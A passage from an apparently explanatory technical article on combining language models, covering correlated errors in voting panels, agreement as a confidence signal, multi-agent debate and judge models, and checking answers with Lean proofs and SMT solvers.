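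Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven companies make the same mistakes. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and in RewardBench, which of two replies is better. For the first three datasets, the answer key is the majority label among 100 people.

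On MNLI the mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates but voted independently, with rough allowance for the difficulty of each item:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
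|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. On the other 29, all nine chose the same wrong label, which independent voters would almost never do. All nine were also wrong on another 22 items, but they didn't all choose the same label.

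Some of these items are open to dispute because the key is only a majority opinion, but ambiguity does not explain most of the effect. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number was still only 2.67. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling more randomly changed almost nothing, but asking for written reasoning lowered the effective number to 1.94. The estimate settled after about 200 items, so a designer can repeat the measurement with a modest sample.

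Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the judges' votes in other ways. The Dawid–Skene method assumes independent errors and, unsurprisingly, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised it to 72.2%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel. Weights that also used the measured correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

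*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three calls to language models for trading signals had a correlation of 0.96. The three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single call, while the majority of three independent votes would have been right 64.9% of the time.

### When every model fails

The effective number of votes does not determine how accurate the panel is. Suppose three models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 100 of them, and each pair is wrong together on 37, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.3 used above. Two very different panels fit this description:

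| Number of questions on which | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| all three are right | 811 | 774 |
| exactly one is wrong | 78 | 189 |
| exactly two are wrong | 111 | 0 |
| all three are wrong | 0 | 37 |

In both panels, the three votes are equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. But panel A's majority is wrong on 111 questions, more than any of its members, while panel B's is wrong on 37. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever a member gives it, would make no mistakes with panel A because at least one member is right on every question. With panel B it would still make 37, because no member answers those questions correctly.

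Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, no statistic calculated from pairs of models can determine how often they all fail at once. The designer has to count these cases directly. Subtracting their share from 100% gives the score of a perfect selector, which no vote can exceed.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many small open models, and counted the questions that every model got wrong. There were 17 among 330 questions from MATH-500, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model scored 83.6% and a perfect selector would have scored 94.8%, so no selection rule could have gained more than 11.2 points over the best model on this sample.

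That 83.6% looks low, because the nine older models in the previous section reached 84.80% by voting on the same benchmark. Chen's program graded answers by matching them, so some of the 17 failures may be right answers that it did not recognize. Anyone who measures this rate can check for such errors by reading the questions that every model failed, since there won't be many.

A standard statistical model with the measured pairwise correlations predicts that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of the questions. For two models the prediction is accurate, but it becomes too low as the pool grows. Chen's explanation is that a small share of questions defeats every model for a common reason. If that share is π, and each model otherwise fails independently with probability α, then all m models fail with probability

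π + (1 − π)α^m.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) reaches a similar limit with a different statistical model, in which a hidden difficulty level affects all voters. By its formula, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters combined by the best possible rule would get 11.7% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

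Question format greatly affects how often all the models fail on the same question. Among 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, Chen found none that every model missed. When 79 of these questions were asked in open-ended form, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model missed. Lucky guesses therefore explain part of the pool's apparent strength on multiple-choice tests.

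In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and their overall average of about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. But a vote among 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

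### Agreement as a confidence score

Many systems treat agreement as a measure of confidence, accepting an answer if most votes support it and otherwise asking a stronger model or a person. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement indicates correctness in three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 50 model answers per question, 265,000 in all, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

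Answers with more agreement were more often right, but the link was weak. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement orders the questions perfectly. It was weakest for the largest model. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the shared answer was wrong. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement was almost no help in identifying correct answers. Agreement was a better predictor for GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned in writing. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% for all its answers.

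Part of the agreement was on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. A system can guard against this by reshuffling the options for each sample, so that a preference for one letter produces disagreement.

A smaller test with 48 GPQA questions suggests that newer models can have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models from different companies can also agree on wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet both missed 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance would predict about five, given how often each model chose each wrong letter. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, but even then, agreement between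 the models is a poor guide to what the test counts as correct.

Disagreement between models can help identify wrong answers. In Kohli's MNLI panel, answers were right 90.9% of the time when the vote was unanimous and 63.1% when it was not. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and scored the answer by how improbable its words were according to the second model. They then calculated how often a wrong answer scored worse than a right one, where guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, this rate reached 0.73 with the second model's scores and 0.59 with the first model's own uncertainty. All their models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and for some pairs the first model's own uncertainty worked better.

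Agreement can therefore help decide which cases to examine first and when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate. But agreement cannot show how many of the agreed answers are wrong, so a system that accepts them automatically also needs random audits of agreed cases. Accounting for shared errors can also change the number of required votes that minimizes expected loss, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models on four tasks.

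### Does mixing model families help?

The usual remedy for shared errors is to build the panel from different model families. This tends to lower the correlation, but the size of the effect varies between studies. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images and found an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. In Kohli's panel the difference was only 0.047, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of that drop comes from having fewer judges, but the figure also implies a higher average correlation, of about 0.44, and the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

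A lower correlation may also matter less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models within and across families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula for false agreement shows that improving accuracy can help as much as increasing diversity. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17.3% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 has about the same effect.

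Mixing models can lower accuracy when the added models are weaker. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared the accuracy of each trio's vote with that of its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points worse on MMLU-Pro and 2 points worse on a mix of easier benchmarks. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average, and their error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the three samples. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which was within the margin of error. The nine-model vote in the previous section, which beat ten samples from one model by about 1.5 points, fits this pattern.

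Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is the best policy if their errors are independent. It may not be if their errors are correlated. On one medical question, a panel of mostly GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got the answer wrong, while a mixed panel averaging 72% got it right. A single question is weak evidence, but on three datasets a selection rule that accounted for overlap between models also did better than picking the most accurate ones.

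If a panel already contains several related models, the designer can limit their influence. Five of Bugaud's 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family. On 2.5% of the questions in the main benchmark, the best model was right but the weighted vote was wrong. Bugaud had each family vote internally and then cast a single vote, which raised the score on those questions by 26 points. But it lowered the score on the easy questions, almost half of the benchmark, by 1.5 points, so there was no overall gain. A version that gave accurate families more weight gained 0.49 points overall, but lost 0.60 points on a benchmark about reading text in images, where the largest family was also the best.

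Models' outputs may be a better measure of their diversity than the names of the companies that made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, much as a zip program would. Two replies that compress much better together than separately have a similar structure. After a correction for length and the mix of characters, model pairs with less similar replies shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the link was modest. Panels of five models selected for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. Correct answers increased only slightly, so many of the avoided errors probably became cases without a majority. The method needs no answer key, so it is an easy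 way to shortlist models before testing them on labelled questions.

Even a well-chosen panel may not improve accuracy enough to justify running several models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, Phi-4. This comparison is fair only if the designer can tell in advance which single model is best. In Kohli's tests, the best model was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A designer should therefore pick the best model using one set of labelled questions from the actual task, then compare it with the panel on another set.

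Whether mixing models appears to help can depend on the comparison. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave a model candidate answers to questions that require combining several news articles, and asked it for a final answer. The model was 9.3 points more accurate when it saw answers from two different models than when it saw one answer twice. With the two models' answers, its accuracy was 1.0 point higher than with one answer shown once and 3.0 points lower than with no candidates, but neither of these differences could be distinguished from chance.

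## Letting agents discuss, or letting one model judge

Voting counts answers without considering the reasons for them. If two of five agents detect a trap in the question, the other three don't receive that information. In a debate they might, because the agents read one another's answers and may revise their own. Alternatively, a judge model can choose among the answers.

### How a debate runs

Most debates follow a simple scheme, which Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe as follows:

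1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent gets the question again, along with its own last reply and those of the other agents. The prompt asks it to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. The program takes a vote among the final answers.

In the coin example from the first section, the agent that answered 1/4 could read that the first coin has already landed and correct itself to 1/2. But an agent that answered 1/2 could read the sophisticated-sounding argument for 1/3 and abandon its correct answer.

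Designs differ in which replies each agent sees and when. Choi and colleagues tested a decentralized version, where every agent sees every reply; a sparse one, where each agent sees only a few neighbours' replies; and a centralized one, where one agent reads all the replies and writes the updated answer. Their agents all revise at the same time. In other systems, agents speak in turn, so later speakers have seen an answer before they write their own.

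### Ending with a vote or with consensus

A debate between agents can end with a vote, even if they still disagree, or continue until enough of them agree, which is called a consensus rule. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using groups of three agents that spoke in turn, each with an expert role written for the task. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted, with another round after a tie. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion stopped once more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. With three agents, the first two thresholds are the same if taken literally, because two agents are enough to meet either.

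With the small model Llama 3 8B, the average scores were:

| Test | One agent, reasoning in writing | Voting rules | Consensus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (several reasoning steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
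| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on average on the three knowledge tests, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on the three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge and voting for reasoning, but the evidence for using voting on reasoning is weak. Most of the 13.2 points come from MuSR, where the 8B model had failed to follow the prompt, and the gap disappears with the larger Llama 3 70B. The two kinds of rule tie on StrategyQA. On SQuAD, which includes some questions that the text doesn't answer, voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus did better on the rest.

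Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, though agents could not vote until the third round. A voting rule that let agents approve as many answers as they liked produced no decision in 59% of cases, often because the agents approved every answer. Longer discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy on StrategyQA. Having each agent write a draft before reading the others' drafts raised accuracy by up to 3.3 points.

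### Debate compared with a plain vote

To find out what the discussion itself contributes, one has to compare the vote after a debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Choi and colleagues did this on seven benchmarks with five agents and debates of two, three or five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, the plain vote had an average accuracy of 0.769. The best debate setting, two decentralized rounds, reached 0.738. In percentages:

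| Benchmark | One agent | Plain vote | Best debate setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| HH-RLHF (which reply people prefer) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
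| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |

The whole gap comes from the arithmetic benchmark. On the other six, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. The result with Llama 3.1 8B was more consistent, with the vote winning on six of the seven benchmarks and averaging 72.4%, against 69.9% for the best debate setting. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate finished within a point of the vote on all four benchmarks. Each benchmark had between 100 and 300 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. But debate costs several times as much as a vote, and these results give little reason to use it.

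Earlier studies had found that debate beats voting. Choi and colleagues trace part of this result to how programs extracted the agents' answers. On GSM8K, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0% when they used an earlier study's extraction method, but voting won by 94.0% to 88.7% when they had agents mark their final answers in a fixed format.

### Why expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent has a positive weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself.

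Let S be the sum of an agent's weights and p its probability of giving the right answer. Suppose it sees n answers, from agents whose average probability of being right is p̄. On average, np̄ of these answers are right, so the agent's expected new probability of being right is

(pS + np̄)/(S + n).

If p̄ = p, this equals p. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so p is 0.6. If all five first answers are right, p rises to 11/15, or 73%. If all five are wrong, p falls to 6/15, or 40%. The expected value of p over all possible outcomes is still 60%.

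The accuracy of the group's vote can still change, and in this example it falls from 68.3% before the debate to 67.5% after one round. All five agents have now learned from the same five answers, so their errors are correlated, and the vote corrects fewer of them.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that agents only count answers, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. The other is that p̄ = p, which holds if the agents start out identical and all see one another, but can fail after a single round if they are arranged in a ring.

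The measured accuracies only partly fit the martingale model. Choi and colleagues describe them as essentially flat over five rounds, which is true on most benchmarks. But on formal logic, the accuracy of Qwen's agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, they averaged 54.0% in the first debate round, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. The martingale model does not predict such losses, so discussion seems to have lowered accuracy on these tasks.

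### Favouring corrections

For debate to help on average, right answers have to influence agents more than wrong ones do. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) extends the model by letting agents give extra weight to answers whose reasoning holds up. This raises belief in the right answer above what counting alone would give exactly when the right answer's share of the extra weight is larger than the belief from counting. If counting gives a belief of 0.6, more than 60% of the extra weight must go to the right answer, and if it gives 0.9, more than 90% must. Agents that are usually right must therefore be very good at assessing arguments for discussion to improve their answers.

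Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal case, in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This raised average accuracy to between 82% and 84%, but it requires the answer key. They then tried two rules that use the majority's answer instead. In one, agents keep any answer that matches the last round's majority, and in the other, they adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules beat ordinary debate, but neither got above 76.3%, slightly worse than a vote without debate.

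Other proposals try to get the extra weight from the models themselves. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* shows that if agents attach confidence scores to their answers, and these scores track correctness, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models for debate so that each agent's private assessment of the discussion favours the correct answer. Both arguments depend on a signal, either the confidence scores or the private assessments, that a designer has to verify on the actual task. In the example from the section on counting votes, weighting nine models by their self-reported confidence made the vote slightly worse.

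### How agents give up right answers

Wynn and colleagues ran two-round debates among three agents, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations. In 21 of 30 comparisons, the vote after the debate was less accurate than the vote before it. All ten groups got worse on CommonsenseQA. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%.

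Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Those are the cases where a debate could improve on a vote, because a lone right answer loses the vote if the other agents agree with one another. Agents that held out in the first round gave way more often in the second.

It can make sense for a single agent to defer to the others if they are usually right. But the vote already counts their opinion, so an agent that adopts it adds nothing new. Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage this by promising agents a payoff for each correct answer and telling them to maximize it. The agents kept their correct answers no more often, and in many cases they abandoned more of them.

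### Confident agreement on false claims

In a large group, small shifts in opinion can add up. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, change their confidence in a claim when they learn another agent's confidence in it. The 45 claims included 15 popular falsehoods, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory. In each test, Dhayalkar put a stated confidence in the model's chat history, added a peer's opinion, and calculated the new confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible number.

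If agents averaged their opinions, the group's mean confidence would stay the same. Across 73,080 measurements, the models often moved beyond both their own opinion and their peer's, or away from the peer's, so the mean shifted. If each round raised the mean by 0.02, thirty rounds would raise it from 0.3 to 0.9.

Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. With four of the eight models, the groups tended to end up believing the false claims, however the agents were connected. This happened in 83% of runs with Qwen2.5-7B and 88% with Gemma 3 4B. When real groups of 12 agents discussed two of the false claims, their average final confidence in them was 0.73 with Qwen, 0.79 with Gemma and 0.14 with Llama 3.1 8B. In the real groups, changing who talked to whom moved the final confidence by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

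Dhayalkar suggests testing a model on known falsehoods in pairs before using it in a group. That test would not have been enough for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, which on average became slightly less confident in false claims in pairs but still came to believe them in groups. Designers should therefore test small groups too. The agents in this study exchanged confidence levels rather than full arguments, and much larger models may behave differently. None of the agents tried to mislead the others, but a later section covers agents that do.

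### Where discussion helps

Zhao and colleagues give a formula for when debate beats a vote. Let V be the share of questions on which the first vote is right, H the share on which it is wrong although some agent proposed the right answer, and N the share on which no agent did. If the debate turns a share R of the H questions and a share I of the N questions into right answers, and spoils a share L of the V questions, the gain over the vote is

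H·R + N·I − V·L.

Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, and H and N questions make up 15% each. A debate that recovers 40% of the H questions and solves 5% of the N questions gains 6.75 percentage points. That gain is wiped out if the debate also changes 9.6% of the vote's right answers to wrong ones.

On eight sets of questions, debate among four agents built on Qwen3-4B averaged 74.79% accuracy, while a vote among 20 samples averaged 71.58%. Most of the gain came from 60 moral questions, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, debate was ahead by only 0.8 points on average. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate, which may mean that a model needs a certain level of ability to recognize a better argument. None of the debates in this section used a current frontier model, which might benefit more.

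Mixed groups sometimes gain from discussion as well. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a group of one GPT-4o mini and two Llama agents improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K, but GPT-4o mini scored 93.2% alone. On MMLU, a group with one agent from each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%. Discussion let the strongest agent persuade some of the others, but a designer who knew which agent was strongest would have done better using it alone. Choi and colleagues gave agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and found that debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

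*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) explains that even if the discussion itself is neutral, diversity can help by raising the chance of success before the debate starts. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 proof that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions, including the presence of a right answer at the start. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

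Discussion should help most when agents hold different information, which none of these benchmarks tested. Suppose one agent has read a contract and another has read an amendment that extends its deadline by ten days. Neither can work out the new deadline alone, so a vote on their first answers could produce it only by luck. Once they share what they have read, both can work it out. The martingale argument does not apply here, because each agent's messages contain facts that the other lacks.

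### Using one model as the judge

Like a debate, a judge model has to recover right answers that the vote missed without overturning too many that the vote got right. In the programming test described in the first section, a judge achieved only about 30% of the improvement possible with a perfect selector.

Judges also have biases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, warn that a judge may prefer the answer with more supporters even when the evidence for it is weaker, and so largely repeat the vote. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which a judge often chose a confident, emotional falsehood over a calmly stated truth. The order of the candidates can also affect the choice, so Choi and colleagues shuffled it when they asked models to compare two replies. Adding judges helps less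 than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Examining where the reasoning diverges

Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor, which compares lines of reasoning only at the points where they part. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, using embeddings, so that the agents' reasoning forms a tree. Shared steps form the trunk, and disagreements form branches.
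3. At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It checks facts, logic, assumptions and the conditions of the question, and picks a branch.
4. The program follows that branch to the next fork, and so on to a final answer. It can keep several branches open, in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, the agents had to work out a pizza order. The auditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another because it counted Kate as a guest, which the question did not support. Because the auditor reads only short excerpts, it uses 973 tokens (word fragments) per question, while an ordinary judge that reads everything uses 1,762. Merging is probably the weak point, because embeddings can miss a "not" (see the first section), and if the program merges two contradictory steps, the auditor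 never receives the disagreement.

Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on forks where they knew which branch led to the right answer, including cases where the majority was wrong. They tested it on the output of four multi-agent systems. The average accuracies on three sets of mathematics problems and MMLU were:

| System | Vote | Ordinary judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 56.31 | 55.87 | 59.92 |
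| DyLan | 55.97 | 55.53 | 59.40 |
| GPTSwarm | 56.73 | 55.65 | 59.77 |
| AgentPrune | 56.08 | 56.19 | 58.77 |

AgentAuditor beat the vote by about 3.2 points on average and the judge by 2.6 to 4.1 points. The judge did worse than the vote in three of the four systems. Some of AgentAuditor's lead over the judge may come from the extra training rather than from the tree.

On GSM8K questions where only a minority of agents were right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65.35% of the time and the judge 6.70%. Where the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97.28% of the time and the judge 89.60%. These figures probably cover only questions on which the agents disagreed, because a judge that rejected a tenth of all correct majority answers would have scored much lower than majority voting on GSM8K, and this judge scored within about two points of it. On AMC, a set of competition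 problems, the judge was much better at choosing correct minority answers, doing so 72.73% of the time compared with AgentAuditor's 81.82%.

The advantage shrinks with better models. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor gained 3.3 to 4.1 points over the vote with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B, where the vote was already right more than 92% of the time. Harder questions would leave more room for improvement, but only if some agent reasons correctly. If all the agents make the same mistake, their reasoning doesn't diverge, so the auditor has no alternatives to compare.

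## Checking answers with proof assistants and solvers

For some questions, mostly in mathematics, logic and programming, a checker can catch even a mistake that every model makes.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. People or models write the statements and proofs in a formal language. Most of the systems in this section use Lean.

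Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. In formal terms, if a = 2k and b = 2m for whole numbers k and m, then there is a whole number n with a + b = 2n. A proof has to supply n and justify the equation. It can give n = k + m and cite the distributive law, by which 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean checks that its library contains a proof of this law, that the law applies to these expressions, and that the result matches the claim. If the proof gave n = km instead, Lean would reject it because the equation would not follow.

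Lean checks proofs with its kernel, which, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, contains only what is needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The programs outside the kernel can be unreliable. A language model can generate a thousand attempts at a proof, and the bad ones only waste computing time because the kernel rejects them.

According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, when Lean accepts a theorem, the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. This guarantee depends on the kernel having no bugs, and it doesn't cover whether the formal statement means what the user intended.

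### How a solver searches for a counterexample

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") needs no proof from the user. It takes a list of conditions, for instance about whole numbers, and determines whether they can all be true at once. To check a claim, the user enters the assumptions together with the opposite of the claim. Suppose the claim is that 2x is greater than 7 for every whole number x greater than 3. The input is:

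x > 3
2x ≤ 7

No whole number meets both conditions, so the solver reports that they are unsatisfiable. The claim therefore has no counterexample and is true. If the claim were 2x > 8, the second line would be 2x ≤ 8, and the solver would return x = 4, which meets both conditions and refutes the claim.

The verdict also depends on how the user declares x. If x can be any real number, the original claim is false, because x = 3.5 meets both conditions. If a model translates a question about people or parcels without requiring whole numbers, the solver can therefore reject a correct answer.

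Anyone can confirm a counterexample by putting it into the conditions. A report that none exists is harder to confirm, because it depends on the solver's whole search, and solvers are large programs. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, by the software team TBTL, describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver. The bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. Some solvers can write out a proof for a smaller program to check, which leaves less code to trust. A solver can also return "unknown", which a later section covers.

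### Selecting an answer by proving it

Users usually ask for an answer, while Lean checks proofs of complete statements. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, select among candidates as follows:

1. A model answers the question several times, and a program removes duplicate answers.
2. A second model translates the question and one of the candidates into a formal statement. Lean checks that the statement is well formed.
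3. The program replaces the candidate in the statement with a blank, which gives a template for all the others.
4. A prover, which is a model trained to write Lean proofs, tries to prove the statement with a candidate filled in.
5. Lean checks the proof, and the system returns the candidate that passes.

If the formal translation is correct, only the right answer has a proof, so an accepted proof shows that the answer is right. A failed search for a proof is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

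Trying to prove each candidate separately takes a lot of compute. Lin and colleagues trained two small provers, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to handle all candidates at once. The prover writes one proof and lists the values for which the proof should work, and Lean tests only those. If all the candidates are whole numbers or decimals, the prover can also list a number that no agent gave.

They tested this on 630 problems from MATH-500 and two competitions, AMC and AIME. Four models gave eight replies to each problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol translated the problems into Lean. The prover had up to eight attempts per problem. If no proof passed, the system returned the winner of a plain vote, a fallback also used by FANS, a 2025 system that a later section describes. The percentages of right answers were as follows, with ranges covering the two sizes of prover:

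| Model that answered | Plain vote | Separate proofs, then vote | Joint proofs, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.9 | 55.6–56.7 | 59.5–59.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.4 | 69.8–70.2 | 70.3–70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.8 | 81.1–81.3 | 81.4–81.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.1 | 94.3–94.4 | 94.6–94.7 |

Joint proofs helped the weakest model most, raising its score by up to 6.9 points over the vote, although some of that gain may come from numbers that the prover itself proposed. At least one of this model's eight replies was right on 66.7% of the problems, so a perfect selector would have gained 13.8 points, about twice as much. The strongest model gained at most 0.6 points, or about four problems. Lean mostly confirmed answers that this model already gave consistently.

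The vote still decided most problems. Even in the best combination, Lean accepted the right answer on only 46.5% of the problems overall, and on at most 10% of the AIME problems in any year. Larger provers would find more proofs. The setup is also a little artificial, since GPT-5.6 Sol could probably have answered most of these questions itself.

Only 0.7% to 1.2% of the answers Lean accepted were wrong, depending on the prover. But the problems with proofs were easier than the rest, so these low error rates don't show that a proof is much more reliable than a vote on the same problem.

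Joint proofs matched the final accuracy of separate proofs while using 16,400 tokens of prover output per problem instead of 104,700, and 45% as much computing time in Lean. A plain vote needs no prover, so if the agents are already right 94% of the time, adding one would use thousands of tokens per problem for very little gain in accuracy.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues removed the right answer from every list of candidates. Letting the prover propose its own numbers raised the share of statements with an accepted answer from 6.6% to 22.3%, so proof search can sometimes find answers the agents didn't propose. The 6.6% is a bad sign, though, because Lean should have accepted nothing when every candidate was wrong and the prover couldn't propose new numbers. Smaller models than GPT-5.6 Sol had translated these problems, and some of the translations were wrong.

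### A valid proof of the wrong statement

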